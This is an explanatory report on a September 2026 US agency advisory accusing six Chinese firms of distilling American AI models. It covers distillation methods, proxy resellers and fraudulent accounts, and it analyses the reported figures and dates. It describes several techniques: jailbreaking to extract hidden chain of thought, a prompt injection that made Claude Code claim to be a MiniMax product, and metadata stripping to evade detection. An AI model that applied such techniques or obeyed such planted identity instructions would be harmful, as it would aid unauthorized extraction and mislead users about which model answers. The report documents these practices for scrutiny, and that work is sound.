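# The distillation tactics described in the September 2026 NSA, FBI and CISA advisory

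## What the advisory is and how distillation works

On 8 September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA (National Security Agency), the FBI (Federal Bureau of Investigation) and CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency), published a joint warning about some Chinese companies distilling frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given time. Distillation is the training of one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026) accuses six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of collecting answers in bulk from American models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT and using them to train their own models.

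### The document and its standing

The document is a cybersecurity advisory, number AA26-251A in CISA's series. US agencies regularly publish advisories that describe how a group of attackers works and tell the likely targets what to look for and what to do about it. Anyone may read and share this one, but its advice is mostly for companies that run AI models. WaterISAC (2026) forwarded it to American water utilities in *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, with a note that the defences were a job for AI developers.

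The agencies want those developers to do three things immediately. The first is to improve their detection of suspicious accounts, prompts and networks. The second is response alteration, in which a provider that suspects distillation subtly changes its answers to make them less useful as training data. The third is to share information among model companies, cloud platforms and resellers, because a campaign spread across several of them may look harmless to each.

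The advisory is not a legal finding. The agencies charged nobody when they published it, so it opened no case in which the accused could contest the evidence, and no judge tested the claims beforehand. Readers have the three agencies' word for them, given in more detail than is usual in such documents, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day, saying they lacked factual and legal grounds, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

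### From prompts to a trained student

The agencies accept that distillation itself is "legitimate and useful", but they object to a use of it that they call malicious, a word that China disputes. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), AI companies routinely distil their own models, using a large model as the teacher for a smaller student model that ends up giving similar answers faster and more cheaply. The procedure is much the same when the teacher belongs to somebody else.

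A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, and repeats. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Distillation adjusts the student's weights until its probabilities favour the sort of text the teacher would write.

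Distillation begins with a choice of prompts. A developer who wants a student that is good at arithmetic word problems gathers or generates many of them, varied in topic and difficulty, because the student learns mainly what the prompts cover. Software then sends each prompt to the teacher and stores the response. In written testimony to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood described the hostile version of the process, in which developers open fraudulent accounts, query the model in bulk to make synthetic data, and train their own models on that data.

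The developer then filters the responses, since some will be wrong, some will be refusals and many will nearly repeat one another. The developer can check arithmetic against known answers, run code to see whether it works, or have another model judge prose. Without this step, the student learns to make the teacher's mistakes.

The process leaves a set of training pairs, each consisting of a prompt stored with the teacher's response. For example, the prompt might be "A full 240-litre tank drains at 8 litres a minute. How long until it is a quarter full?" and the response "A quarter of 240 litres is 60 litres, so 180 litres must drain out. At 8 litres a minute that takes 180 ÷ 8 = 22.5 minutes." This pair is about sixty tokens long.

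The last step, supervised fine-tuning, is further training of a model on example requests paired with good responses. The student reads the prompt and then the teacher's response one token at a time, and at each point the training software looks up how probable the student thought the teacher's next token was. Call the prompt x and the tokens of the response y₁, y₂ and so on up to yₙ. The quantity that training tries to make small, the loss, is

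loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

where p is the student's probability for a token given everything before it. If the student, having read as far as "so", gives the token "180" a probability of 0.2, that token adds 1.61 to the loss. The software nudges the weights in the direction that lowers the total. Once the student gives "180" a probability of 0.6, the same token adds only 0.51. Over a large number of pairs, the student picks up the teacher's habits of setting out a problem along with its answers.

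In textbook distillation, the student model is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, including those the teacher did not pick. This provides far more information per example than the teacher's text alone. A developer distilling its own model has access to these probabilities, but an outside customer normally gets little besides text and has to compensate by using more examples.

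### Scores in place of answers

A teacher's outputs can also be used for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts at a task, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a task with no single right answer, such as replying to an angry customer, the student might draft eight replies. The teacher marks each one out of ten against a list of criteria, such as whether it addresses the complaint and whether it promises anything the shop can't deliver. Training then raises the probability of the drafts that scored above average and lowers that of the rest. The student learns only from its own drafts and the teacher's marks, without seeing a model answer. With a good enough grader, the student can in principle become better at the task than the teacher, which is much harder to achieve through plain imitation.

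NSA, CISA and FBI say the companies distilled "SFT optimization" (supervised fine-tuning) and reinforcement learning, as well as mathematics and software engineering. The first two are training methods rather than skills a model has. The agencies most likely mean that the companies used outputs from American models as material for both kinds of training.

Nobody copies the teacher's weights in either case. They stay on the provider's servers, and the student has its own, often in a different number and arrangement. A stolen weights file would be a different and more complete loss, although words like "extraction" and "theft" can suggest one. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems, uses the phrase "a functional copy of a private model" in its entry for this kind of attack. But in the text reproduced by PromptRiskDB's *Extract AI Model*, the attacker collects the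 target's outputs in a dataset and trains a separate model on them offline. The distiller therefore still needs a capable model to start from and the computing power to train it. The student resembles the teacher most in the areas the distiller's prompts covered.

### What providers sell, and what they hold back

Most distillation by outsiders runs through an API, the interface that software uses to send requests to a model. A request and its response make up one exchange. Providers normally bill API customers for the tokens they send and the tokens the model writes, which is why figures for distillation are given in exchanges and tokens. Chat subscribers instead pay a flat monthly fee for an allowance of use.

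Companies sell access to their models through their own APIs, and cloud providers and aggregators sell access to many of the same models. Aggregators are services that offer many companies' models through a single interface. The agencies use "transfer station" to mean a gray-market proxy that resells access to US models. Each request carries metadata, such as the account, the network address and the software in use. Providers use this metadata to identify who is sending the request, but a reseller in the middle can replace the customer's metadata with its own.

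Before answering a hard question, current models usually write out their reasoning step by step. Providers often hide this chain of thought from customers or show only a summary. The tank problem shows why a distiller would want it. A response that includes the working teaches the student a method it can use on other tanks, whereas "22.5 minutes" alone teaches it one fact about one tank. SecureWorld likewise attributes the interest in chain-of-thought data to the fact that it teaches the student methodology as well as facts.

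The large American providers' terms of use, which customers accept when they open an account, forbid using outputs to build competing models. The motive is partly commercial. Just Security points out that frontier laboratories spend billions on training and try to recover the money through subscriptions and API fees, while a rival that learns from the outputs pays only the fees. Breaking these terms is primarily a breach of contract. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the US government accused Chinese companies of distilling "illegally", but in their executive summary the agencies make the narrower charge of unauthorized access and violated terms of use.

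Regional restrictions apply in addition to the contract. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and it gives national security as the reason in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. A laboratory in Beijing that wants Claude's outputs therefore has to get around these restrictions before it can send its first prompt, and much of the conduct described in the advisory consists of ways companies did so.

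### Seven months of complaints

In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that outsiders had distilled their models, as Lawfare recounts. OpenAI did so in a memo to the House select committee. Mahmood told the same committee that the memo accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of running "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines". Google cited one attack of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. On 23 April the White House made a similar accusation in National Science and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4), signed by Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* quotes Kratsios as alleging "coordinated campaigns"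 that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection, and jailbreaking, meaning prompts designed to make a model break its own rules, to expose proprietary information. Kratsios also warned that distillation can strip out the original model's guardrails, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. That is plausible, since a student trained on pairs about coding sees few refusals. The memorandum promised that the government would share information with American companies, help develop best practices against distillation and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The security newsletter Risky Business found these measures underwhelming. The advisory provides some of the promised information and best practices, and SecureWorld reads it as the technical companion to the policy in NSTM-4.

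### The ATLAS catalogue and the four "novel" practices

The agencies organised what they had observed using MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE is a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, and ATLAS is the AI counterpart of ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. Both separate an attacker's aims from the means. In ATLAS, a "tactic" is the reason for an action, such as gaining access to a model, and a "technique" is a way of achieving it. The guide *MITRE ATLAS* counts sixteen tactics. Most of what people loosely call the distillers' tactics would be techniques in ATLAS. SecureWorld takes the choice of framework as a sign that the government wants the conduct handled as the work of an adversary, with stages running from preparation to the removal of data, and not as a quarrel between businesses.

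SecureWorld highlights four of the practices that the agencies matched to ATLAS: transfer stations, access through fraudulent accounts, jailbreaking to extract chain of thought, and rapid retargeting to newly released models. Matching a practice to ATLAS classifies it but adds no evidence that it took place. Part of the ATLAS catalogue is based on the same events, since it includes a case study, reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Model Distillation Campaigns Targeting Anthropic Claude*, of the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February.

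Four other practices were not in the catalogue, and the agencies present them as novel. Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* lists them as premium subscription tier exploitation, running bulk-bought premium subscriptions across pooled accounts; centralized request routing infrastructure, a single system that controls requests to many models and providers; automated request metadata sanitization, removing identifying details before a request is sent; and systematic quota and cost optimization, choosing routes by price and remaining allowance.

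"Novel" here means only that ATLAS had no entry for the techniques, and the catalogue is still growing. Cunningham (2026), of MITRE, lists new techniques, defences and case studies among its recent additions. In a passage that Paganini (2026) quotes in *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models*, the agencies nevertheless call the use of techniques outside ATLAS a sign of "significant organizational investment" and "operational maturity". That may well be true of the companies, but the lack of an ATLAS entry doesn't prove it. Plenty of honest customers who buy AI services in quantity also send their requests through one central system and look for the cheapest route. It is harder to explain stripping out the metadata that would identify the sender as a way to save money.

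## How much was taken, and by which companies

The NSA, CISA and FBI put the total at "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" since at least late 2024. The figure covers six companies and four families of American models: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. According to SecureWorld, the agencies also report thousands to millions of queries on a single topic, which they describe as "far exceeding legitimate use".

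### What the headline figure implies

If "billions" of tokens and "millions" of exchanges mean two billion and two million, the smallest amounts the plurals allow, the average is 1,000 tokens per exchange. That is about seventeen times the length of the water-tank example in the previous section, counting prompt and response together. Two billion tokens over nine million exchanges would average about 220 each, which would suit short factual answers, while nine billion over two million would average 4,500, which would suit long worked solutions with code. "Billions" could also mean hundreds of billions.

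Even an exact total would be of little use for judging the effect on training. Nobody outside the companies knows how many responses survived filtering, or whether the companies used them as answers for the student model to imitate or as grades for its own attempts. Much of the total may also be repetition if the agencies counted prompts as well as responses, because a coding agent normally resends the whole conversation with every step. A forty-step session can include the same opening instructions forty times.

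How large the amount seems depends on what it is compared with. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text before any fine-tuning, so two billion tokens would add about a hundredth of one percent. However, it reported using only about 800,000 examples in the main round of supervised fine-tuning for R1, its reasoning model, and two million good exchanges would be more than twice that. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that when Anthropic tested distillation on its own models, it brought significant gains in coding, reasoning and agentic work (tasks in which a model takes many steps with tools) from fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns collected. A fairly small number of exchanges can therefore matter a good deal if the distiller chooses the prompts well.

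The lower end of the per-topic figure is weak evidence of distillation. A business that uses a model to sort customer emails may well send thousands of queries on one topic in a day. Millions would be harder to explain as ordinary use, though a large customer could reach that too.

### What the agencies say about each company

The agencies give much more detail about the companies than about the totals. The table summarizes their entries, and its details for Z.AI come from SecureWorld.

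| Company | Period | US models named | Abilities sought | Model said to have benefited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1; GPT-4, 4o, 4 Mini, 4 Nano, GPT-5; Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews; Grok 4 | Legal work, rule-driven API tasks, writing from chain-of-thought drafts, agentic functions, question answering, coaching, creative and occupational writing, supervised fine-tuning | V3, R1 |
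| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4, 4.5 and 4.5 Thinking, Opus 4.1, Fable 5; GPT-3, 4o, 4o mini, GPT-5, 5 Codex, 5 Pro, GPT-oss-20b; Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Image, Nano Banana; Grok Code Fast-1 | Software engineering, mathematics, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Kimi K2, Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | "Claude-4", Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet; GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service dialogue, image and character creation, combining training methods | Qwen family |
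| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4, Opus; Gemini 1, 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro | Chain-of-thought reasoning, software engineering, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5; GPT-5 Mini, 5 Pro, 5.1, 5.1 Codex, 5.2 | Coding, agentic functions | Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5; Claude Opus 4.8 | Chain-of-thought reasoning | SecureWorld names none |

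The entries vary widely in detail. StepFun's lists nine models by version, while Alibaba's lists "Claude Opus", which could be any of several models with different abilities. Few entries give quantities. The agencies attribute billions of tokens to Z.AI alone, and Z.AI could account for the entire headline figure. For Moonshot, CyberScoop reports "millions of queries".

The entries also include activity that is not distillation. The agencies write that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to generate and refine code for its own internal software. This may have broken Anthropic's rules on who can be a customer, but writing software with a model does not train another one. MiniMax also tried prompt injection, planting instructions in the text a model reads, to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. The agencies do not explain why, but this could have been meant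 to stop the tool from calling itself Claude in answers that MiniMax planned to train on or show to customers.

### Dates that do not fit

The DeepSeek entry has a problem with dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek drew on twelve models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, and they date R1 to early 2025. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Of the twelve models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available by then. "GPT-4 Mini" might be a third, if the agencies mean GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in July 2024. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, a month after R1.

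Four of the models were released too late, or nearly too late, even for the period the agencies give. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 followed in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out on 29 September, well after the middle of the year.

DeepSeek kept the names V3 and R1 for later versions, which explains part of the list. It updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May 2025, so the updated R1 could have learned from Claude 3.7 or the Gemini 2.5 previews. But the May version was the last R1, and it came out before any of the four late models, so only later versions of V3 could have used them. DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025, an experimental V3.2 on the same day as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the finished V3.2 in December. If "V3" includes V3.2 and "mid-2025" should read "late 2025", the whole list becomes possible. The agencies make neither correction. At least one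 detail in the entry as written is therefore wrong, but DeepSeek may still have used the listed models at other times.

The dates in the MiniMax entry also conflict, though the discrepancy is smaller. The agencies write that outputs from Gemini 3 Pro helped to improve M2, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, the month before Google released Gemini 3 Pro. MiniMax released an update, M2.1, in December, so the agencies may again be using one name, "M2", for a whole series.

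CyberScoop counts eighteen American models on the list for Moonshot, but two of the entries are questionable. OpenAI published the weights of one, GPT-oss-20b, in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence. Anyone may download the model, run it on their own computers and use it commercially, without an OpenAI account. Training on its output would not be the unauthorized access that the agencies object to. The other entry, "Nano Banana", is the popular name for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which is already on the list as "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image". The agencies could mean the later Nano Banana Pro, but they do not say so.

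GPT-3 is also an odd entry. OpenAI released it in 2020 and had withdrawn the original models from its API by early 2024, more than a year before the campaign the agencies describe. A company with access to GPT-5 would have had little to learn from it anyway. The agencies may mean GPT-3.5, or o3, an OpenAI reasoning model with a similar name. The list still has fifteen models without these three entries, so the accusation against Moonshot doesn't depend on them. But the entries suggest that nobody checked the lists closely against the developers' catalogues before publication.

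### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic is the only provider that has published counts for several of the six companies, first in February and again in September. It can see the requests that reach Claude, so it is better placed to count them than any outsider. It also has an interest in the matter, because it sells Claude and has used the campaigns to argue for keeping advanced chips from China. The table compares the two sets of figures. All of them are minimums, and the daily averages are calculated from them.

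| Company | February 2026 | September 2026 | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million | May to July 2026 | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July 2026 | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | 860,000 |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 200,000 |
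| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | – | – |
| SenseTime | not named | no count | – | – |

In February, MiniMax accounted for almost four fifths of the 16 million exchanges. Alibaba accounts for roughly the same share of the September counts, which add up to about 190 million. Ranking the companies by total is misleading because Anthropic watched them for different lengths of time. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its average rate over the two weeks Anthropic watched it was more than three times Moonshot's.

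These numbers are hard to reconcile with the agencies' headline. At 1,000 tokens each, 190 million exchanges would total 190 billion tokens. To keep the total under ten billion, the average exchange would have to be shorter than the water-tank example, which is implausible for campaigns aimed at coding and long reasoning. Either the agencies used "billions" and "millions" very loosely, or they counted something narrower than Anthropic did.

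The rise from 16 million to 190 million does not show how much distillation grew. Anthropic gave no start or end dates for its February counts, so their rate can't be compared with the later one. The company also improved its detection during the year, which can raise the count even when the amount of traffic stays the same. The September total leaves out MiniMax, which had the largest count in February.

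The exchanges counted also differ in kind. Anthropic's February post describes prompts written to draw out particular abilities, but by September the counts included other traffic. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own models' work. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period, and Anthropic found that Moonshot had saved at least some such exchanges for training. If Moonshot showed a customer an answer and then discarded it, that would be resale under a false name, but not distillation.

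Anthropic attributed more than three million exchanges over ten days in June to Z.AI. In most of them, Z.AI asked Claude to clean up material it had already collected. In others, Claude graded outputs from other models or wrote practice tasks. Counting all of these exchanges is reasonable because they help to train a student model. But the total is larger than the number of new examples, because the same piece of reasoning can be counted once when Z.AI collects it and again when Claude cleans it up.

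Anthropic has published two overlapping totals for Alibaba. In a letter of 10 June to the leaders of the US Senate Banking Committee, reported by The Standard, it counted more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, made through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. The September report's total of 151 million covers May to July, so adding the two would count all of May and the first five days of June twice. If both are complete, at least 122 million exchanges took place after 5 June. That would be about 2.2 million a day, against 640,000 a day in the period covered by the letter. Such an increase is possible, since Anthropic reports a peak of nearly three million exchanges in a day. Anthropic may also have gone back over May and found traffic it had missed.

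Account totals are harder to interpret than exchange totals. On Alibaba's busiest day, its traffic came from more than 3,500 accounts, averaging roughly 850 exchanges each. The February figures average only about 690 exchanges per account over the whole period counted. Providers close accounts and the operators open new ones, so a total for several weeks depends as much on how quickly the provider closes accounts as on the size of the operation. Companies can also share accounts. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through some of the accounts that Alibaba used.

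Google's only comparable figure, the 100,000-query attack on Gemini that it cited in February, is far smaller than these figures. Distillers may prefer Claude, Google may detect less, or Google may have chosen to describe one incident while Anthropic added up many. So little has been published about Gemini, GPT and Grok that nobody outside government and the companies can work out a total for all American models.

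### Why the lists of companies differ

The American government named more companies as 2026 went on. In the spring, a State Department cable to diplomats named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, TechRadar reported. Anthropic had named the same three companies in a February post. By September the agencies had added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. Anthropic added Alibaba, Z.AI, Xiaomi and SenseTime that month, but not StepFun.

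StepFun's absence is surprising, because the agencies accuse it of distilling four Claude models. Timing may explain it. The agencies date StepFun's campaign to late 2025 and early 2026, while Anthropic's September report covers campaigns detected since February. StepFun's traffic could have stopped by February, and Anthropic may not have traced it to StepFun before publishing its first post. The agencies may also have learned of StepFun from someone other than Anthropic.

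The agencies may have left out Xiaomi because its 400,000 exchanges are few beside Alibaba's and took place in March and April 2026, later than most of the activity in the agencies' entries. They may have left out SenseTime because, according to Anthropic, it bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so an investigator looking for bulk queries from SenseTime might have found very few. MiniMax has no count in September for a similar reason. Anthropic says it collected exchanges through a reseller it secretly owned, whose customers typed the prompts.

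### Where the agencies got their information

The agencies cite almost nothing in their entries on the companies. The DeepSeek entry has a single footnote, which cites the company's technical report for the $5.6 million training cost that the agencies dispute. They give no source for the lists of models and abilities.

Some other parts of the advisory closely follow Anthropic's February post. SecureWorld notes that the agencies cite industry disclosures of proxy networks with tens of thousands of accounts, and Anthropic had described one with more than 20,000. CyberScoop's list of the abilities Moonshot wanted includes agentic reasoning, coding and data analysis, and computer vision, all of which appear in Anthropic's post in nearly the same words. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) describes prompts that asked a model to imagine and narrate the reasoning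 behind an answer it had already given, a technique Anthropic had reported seeing in DeepSeek's traffic. The agencies' claim that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours also matches the February post.

On these points, the agencies and Anthropic should count as a single source, even when the same claim appears in both documents. The agencies may have checked Anthropic's evidence in private, and three of them endorsed its conclusions, which adds some credibility.

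Other parts must have come from elsewhere, because Anthropic cannot see what customers ask of GPT, Gemini or Grok, and more than half the models listed for DeepSeek and Moonshot belong to its competitors. OpenAI, Google and xAI could have supplied those names, or the agencies could have collected them through their own intelligence work. In July 2026 Kratsios, a senior White House official, wrote on X that "We have information" that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable for its K3 model, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). The agencies repeated the accusation in September. Anthropic wrote in its own report that month that Moonshot sent most of its relayed requests to the Opus models, and the attempt on Fable it described was by Z.AI. The government therefore seems to know something about Moonshot that Anthropic has not published, although Anthropic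 could have told officials privately.

The dates also suggest that the agencies used separate, older material. They say DeepSeek's collection ended in mid-2025 and Alibaba's took place in late 2025, but the traffic that Anthropic counted for both companies in September dates from 2026. If the agencies had copied Anthropic's latest findings, they would very likely have included the largest campaign Anthropic had ever measured.

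The wording of the lists suggests that the agencies may have obtained a company's internal record of which teacher models it used for which datasets. Phrases like "coach/assistant capabilities" and "functional creation optimization" read more like labels on training datasets, perhaps in translation, than a security analyst's description of network traffic. Such a record would also explain why the lists include GPT-oss-20b, since an engineer would note every teacher regardless of its licence, and why they contain duplicate names and informal ones like Nano Banana. This is a guess, and a careless compilation of provider reports could produce the same oddities. But an internal record would be much stronger evidence than provider reports, because it would show that the outputs went into training, which a provider can normally only infer from the prompts it receives.

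Some support for the starting date comes from outside the agencies and Anthropic. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. When R1 came out, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Neither Microsoft nor Sacks has published the underlying data, but Microsoft's observation is earlier than anything Anthropic has reported and concerns a different provider.

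### What the companies have replied

Representatives of the six companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the accusations, according to a Bloomberg story published by Deccan Chronicle as *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. Alibaba did not comment on Anthropic's letter in June either, The Standard reported.

The Chinese government has responded instead, but only in general terms. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that the foreign ministry did not address any of the allegations against individual companies. The commerce ministry had earlier defended Moonshot over Kimi K3. It denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s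 Question*, a translation with a summary by a Georgetown University research centre. Neither ministry offered a different account of where the companies' training data came from.

DeepSeek gave such an account a year before the advisory, in answer to referees of its paper on R1. *Nature* published the paper in September 2025, along with the referees' questions and DeepSeek's replies. DeepSeek wrote that R1's base model, the original V3, had learned from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that the company had not deliberately added synthetic data from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that many of the web pages contained answers written by those models, so V3 might have learned from them indirectly. It also told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying examples of reasoning from OpenAI.

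DeepSeek's denial covers only the original V3 and R1, and its statements about other companies' models are only about OpenAI's, not Claude, Gemini or Grok. It can't cover the later versions of V3, which are the only ones that could have learned from GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. DeepSeek and the agencies directly contradict each other only over the GPT models that were available before R1 came out. OpenAI's traffic logs for late 2024 could show whether DeepSeek was collecting answers in bulk then, but OpenAI has not published them. Settling what went into R1 would require DeepSeek's training data, which the company has not released either.

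## Buying access through proxies and false accounts

All six companies are headquartered in China, and none can open an account directly with Anthropic or OpenAI. The agencies describe several ways around this, most of which involve resellers. The resellers also serve many people who have no plans to train a model, so it is hard to tell who is behind any particular request.

### Restrictions on both sides

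Anthropic has the most thorough controls. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) lists a phone number, a foreign credit card and a matching billing address as requirements for new customers. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to any business more than half owned by companies from an unsupported region, wherever it operates, so a Chinese group can no longer buy access through a subsidiary in Singapore. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking selected users for a government photo ID and a live selfie.

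OpenAI does not offer its API in China either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI warns customers they may lose their accounts if they use or resell the API from an unsupported country. It also mentions regional limits on Google's Gemini.

Qian explains that Chinese rules require a company to file with the authorities and pass a security assessment before it offers an AI service, and that most transfer stations do neither. According to SecureWorld, the agencies describe transfer stations as a way around both Chinese and American controls. But the Chinese rules, which date from 2023, cover services offered to the public and exempt companies that use AI only for their own research. A laboratory that collects Claude's answers for training is therefore mainly breaking Anthropic's rules. Enforcement in China is also light. Qian finds the government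 "not today especially motivated" to keep developers away from American models, although a reseller runs more risk as it grows.

### Four routes, often combined

The agencies name four routes: the developers' own APIs, cloud providers, aggregators and transfer stations. A Chinese company that uses a developer's own API needs an account with false details or in someone else's name. The developer holds the registration and payment records, so it has more information to check on this route than on the others.

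When a customer buys Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft, the provider signs the contract and sends the bill, so Anthropic may know much less about the customer. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, cites reports that Ant Group and ByteDance reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* names Microsoft Azure as one of those services. Neither company is among the six, and their engineers may have wanted Claude for ordinary programming.

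Aggregators are usually lawful businesses. OpenRouter, a well-known American one, charges standard rates under open agreements with the developers, according to Qian. NSA, CISA and FBI write that the aggregators the companies used "automatically obfuscate user metadata to avoid detection". An honest aggregator may also pass on little information about its customers, either to protect their privacy or because it sends all requests through its own account. A distiller can exploit this without the aggregator's help.

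Transfer stations differ from aggregators mainly in what they conceal. Zhang and colleagues, who call them "shadow APIs", looked for services that sell access on their own credentials, don't disclose where their supply comes from and serve regions the developer has blocked. They found seventeen, four of which have since shut down. Anonymous individuals ran fifteen of the seventeen, and only one had a valid corporate registration in China.

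A transfer station needs its own access to the models, so it often uses the other routes to get it. In February, Anthropic described proxy services that spread their traffic across Anthropic's API and several cloud platforms at once. If one platform closes an account, the service can carry on through the others.

### One request, there and back

Suppose a programmer in Hangzhou wants Claude to find a bug. She buys credit from a transfer station through Alipay or WeChat and sets her programming tool to contact the station instead of Anthropic. The tool sends her question and code to the station's server outside China. The station checks her balance, picks one of the accounts in its pool and forwards the question as if the holder of that account had asked it. The station then receives Claude's answer, charges her for the tokens and sends her the answer.

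| Party | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | The answer, and the name of the model she asked for | Which model really answered, whose account the station used, who keeps a copy |
| Transfer station | The whole question and answer, her network address, her payment | What she does with the answer |
| Anthropic | The question and answer, the account's registration and payment details, the station's network address | Who she is, where she is, whether the account's next request is also hers |

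Qian also describes longer chains, in which smaller resellers buy access wholesale from a transfer station and sell it on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. The station then doesn't know who the programmer is either. Other specialists supply the accounts, foreign phone numbers and payment cards. Hardly anyone runs the whole chain, so when a developer shuts down one operator, the next can use the same suppliers and sell to the same customers.

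Team Cymru, a security company that studies internet traffic, confirmed 10,867 of these servers in eight days of scanning data and later found more than 80,000, according to *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (Markovic, 2026). The first 10,867 were on 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11 percent of them. Nearly all ran one of two free programs by the same developer. There are probably far fewer businesses than servers, since one reseller can run many servers.

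### How resellers undercut the official price

Transfer stations usually charge one yuan, about 14 US cents, for tokens that cost a dollar from Anthropic, according to Qian. Some charge much less. In *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, Lenhard (2026) found $3,333 of Anthropic credit on sale for 425 yuan, about $60, or less than two cents per dollar of credit. Lenhard gives the rate as 13 cents of usage per dollar spent, which must be a mistake, because 0.13 is the price in yuan of a dollar's worth of usage. The ten cheapest of the 49 stations Lenhard tracks had median discounts of 94 to 98 percent.

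Part of the saving comes from misusing the developers' offers. Resellers register accounts in bulk to collect free trial credit, buy other people's unused allowances, exploit discounts for schools and companies, and split flat-rate subscriptions among several customers.

Some of the access is also stolen. In September, Anthropic reported that proxy services open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen credit cards. They also use stolen API keys, the credentials that let a company's software use its account, and the key's owner gets the bill. Access obtained this way costs the reseller almost nothing. Qian could not establish how much of the supply is stolen.

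Some resellers also cheat their customers by answering with a cheaper model than the one they advertise. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model offerings from three of the seventeen services they studied. They sent each offering set questions and compared its answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 failed this test, which is called fingerprinting. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 percent through the official API and about 37 percent through the resellers. Fingerprinting can show only that a substitution is probable, and the researchers tested GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models but not Claude. Still, a customer who pays a transfer station for Claude Opus has no direct way to check which model answered.

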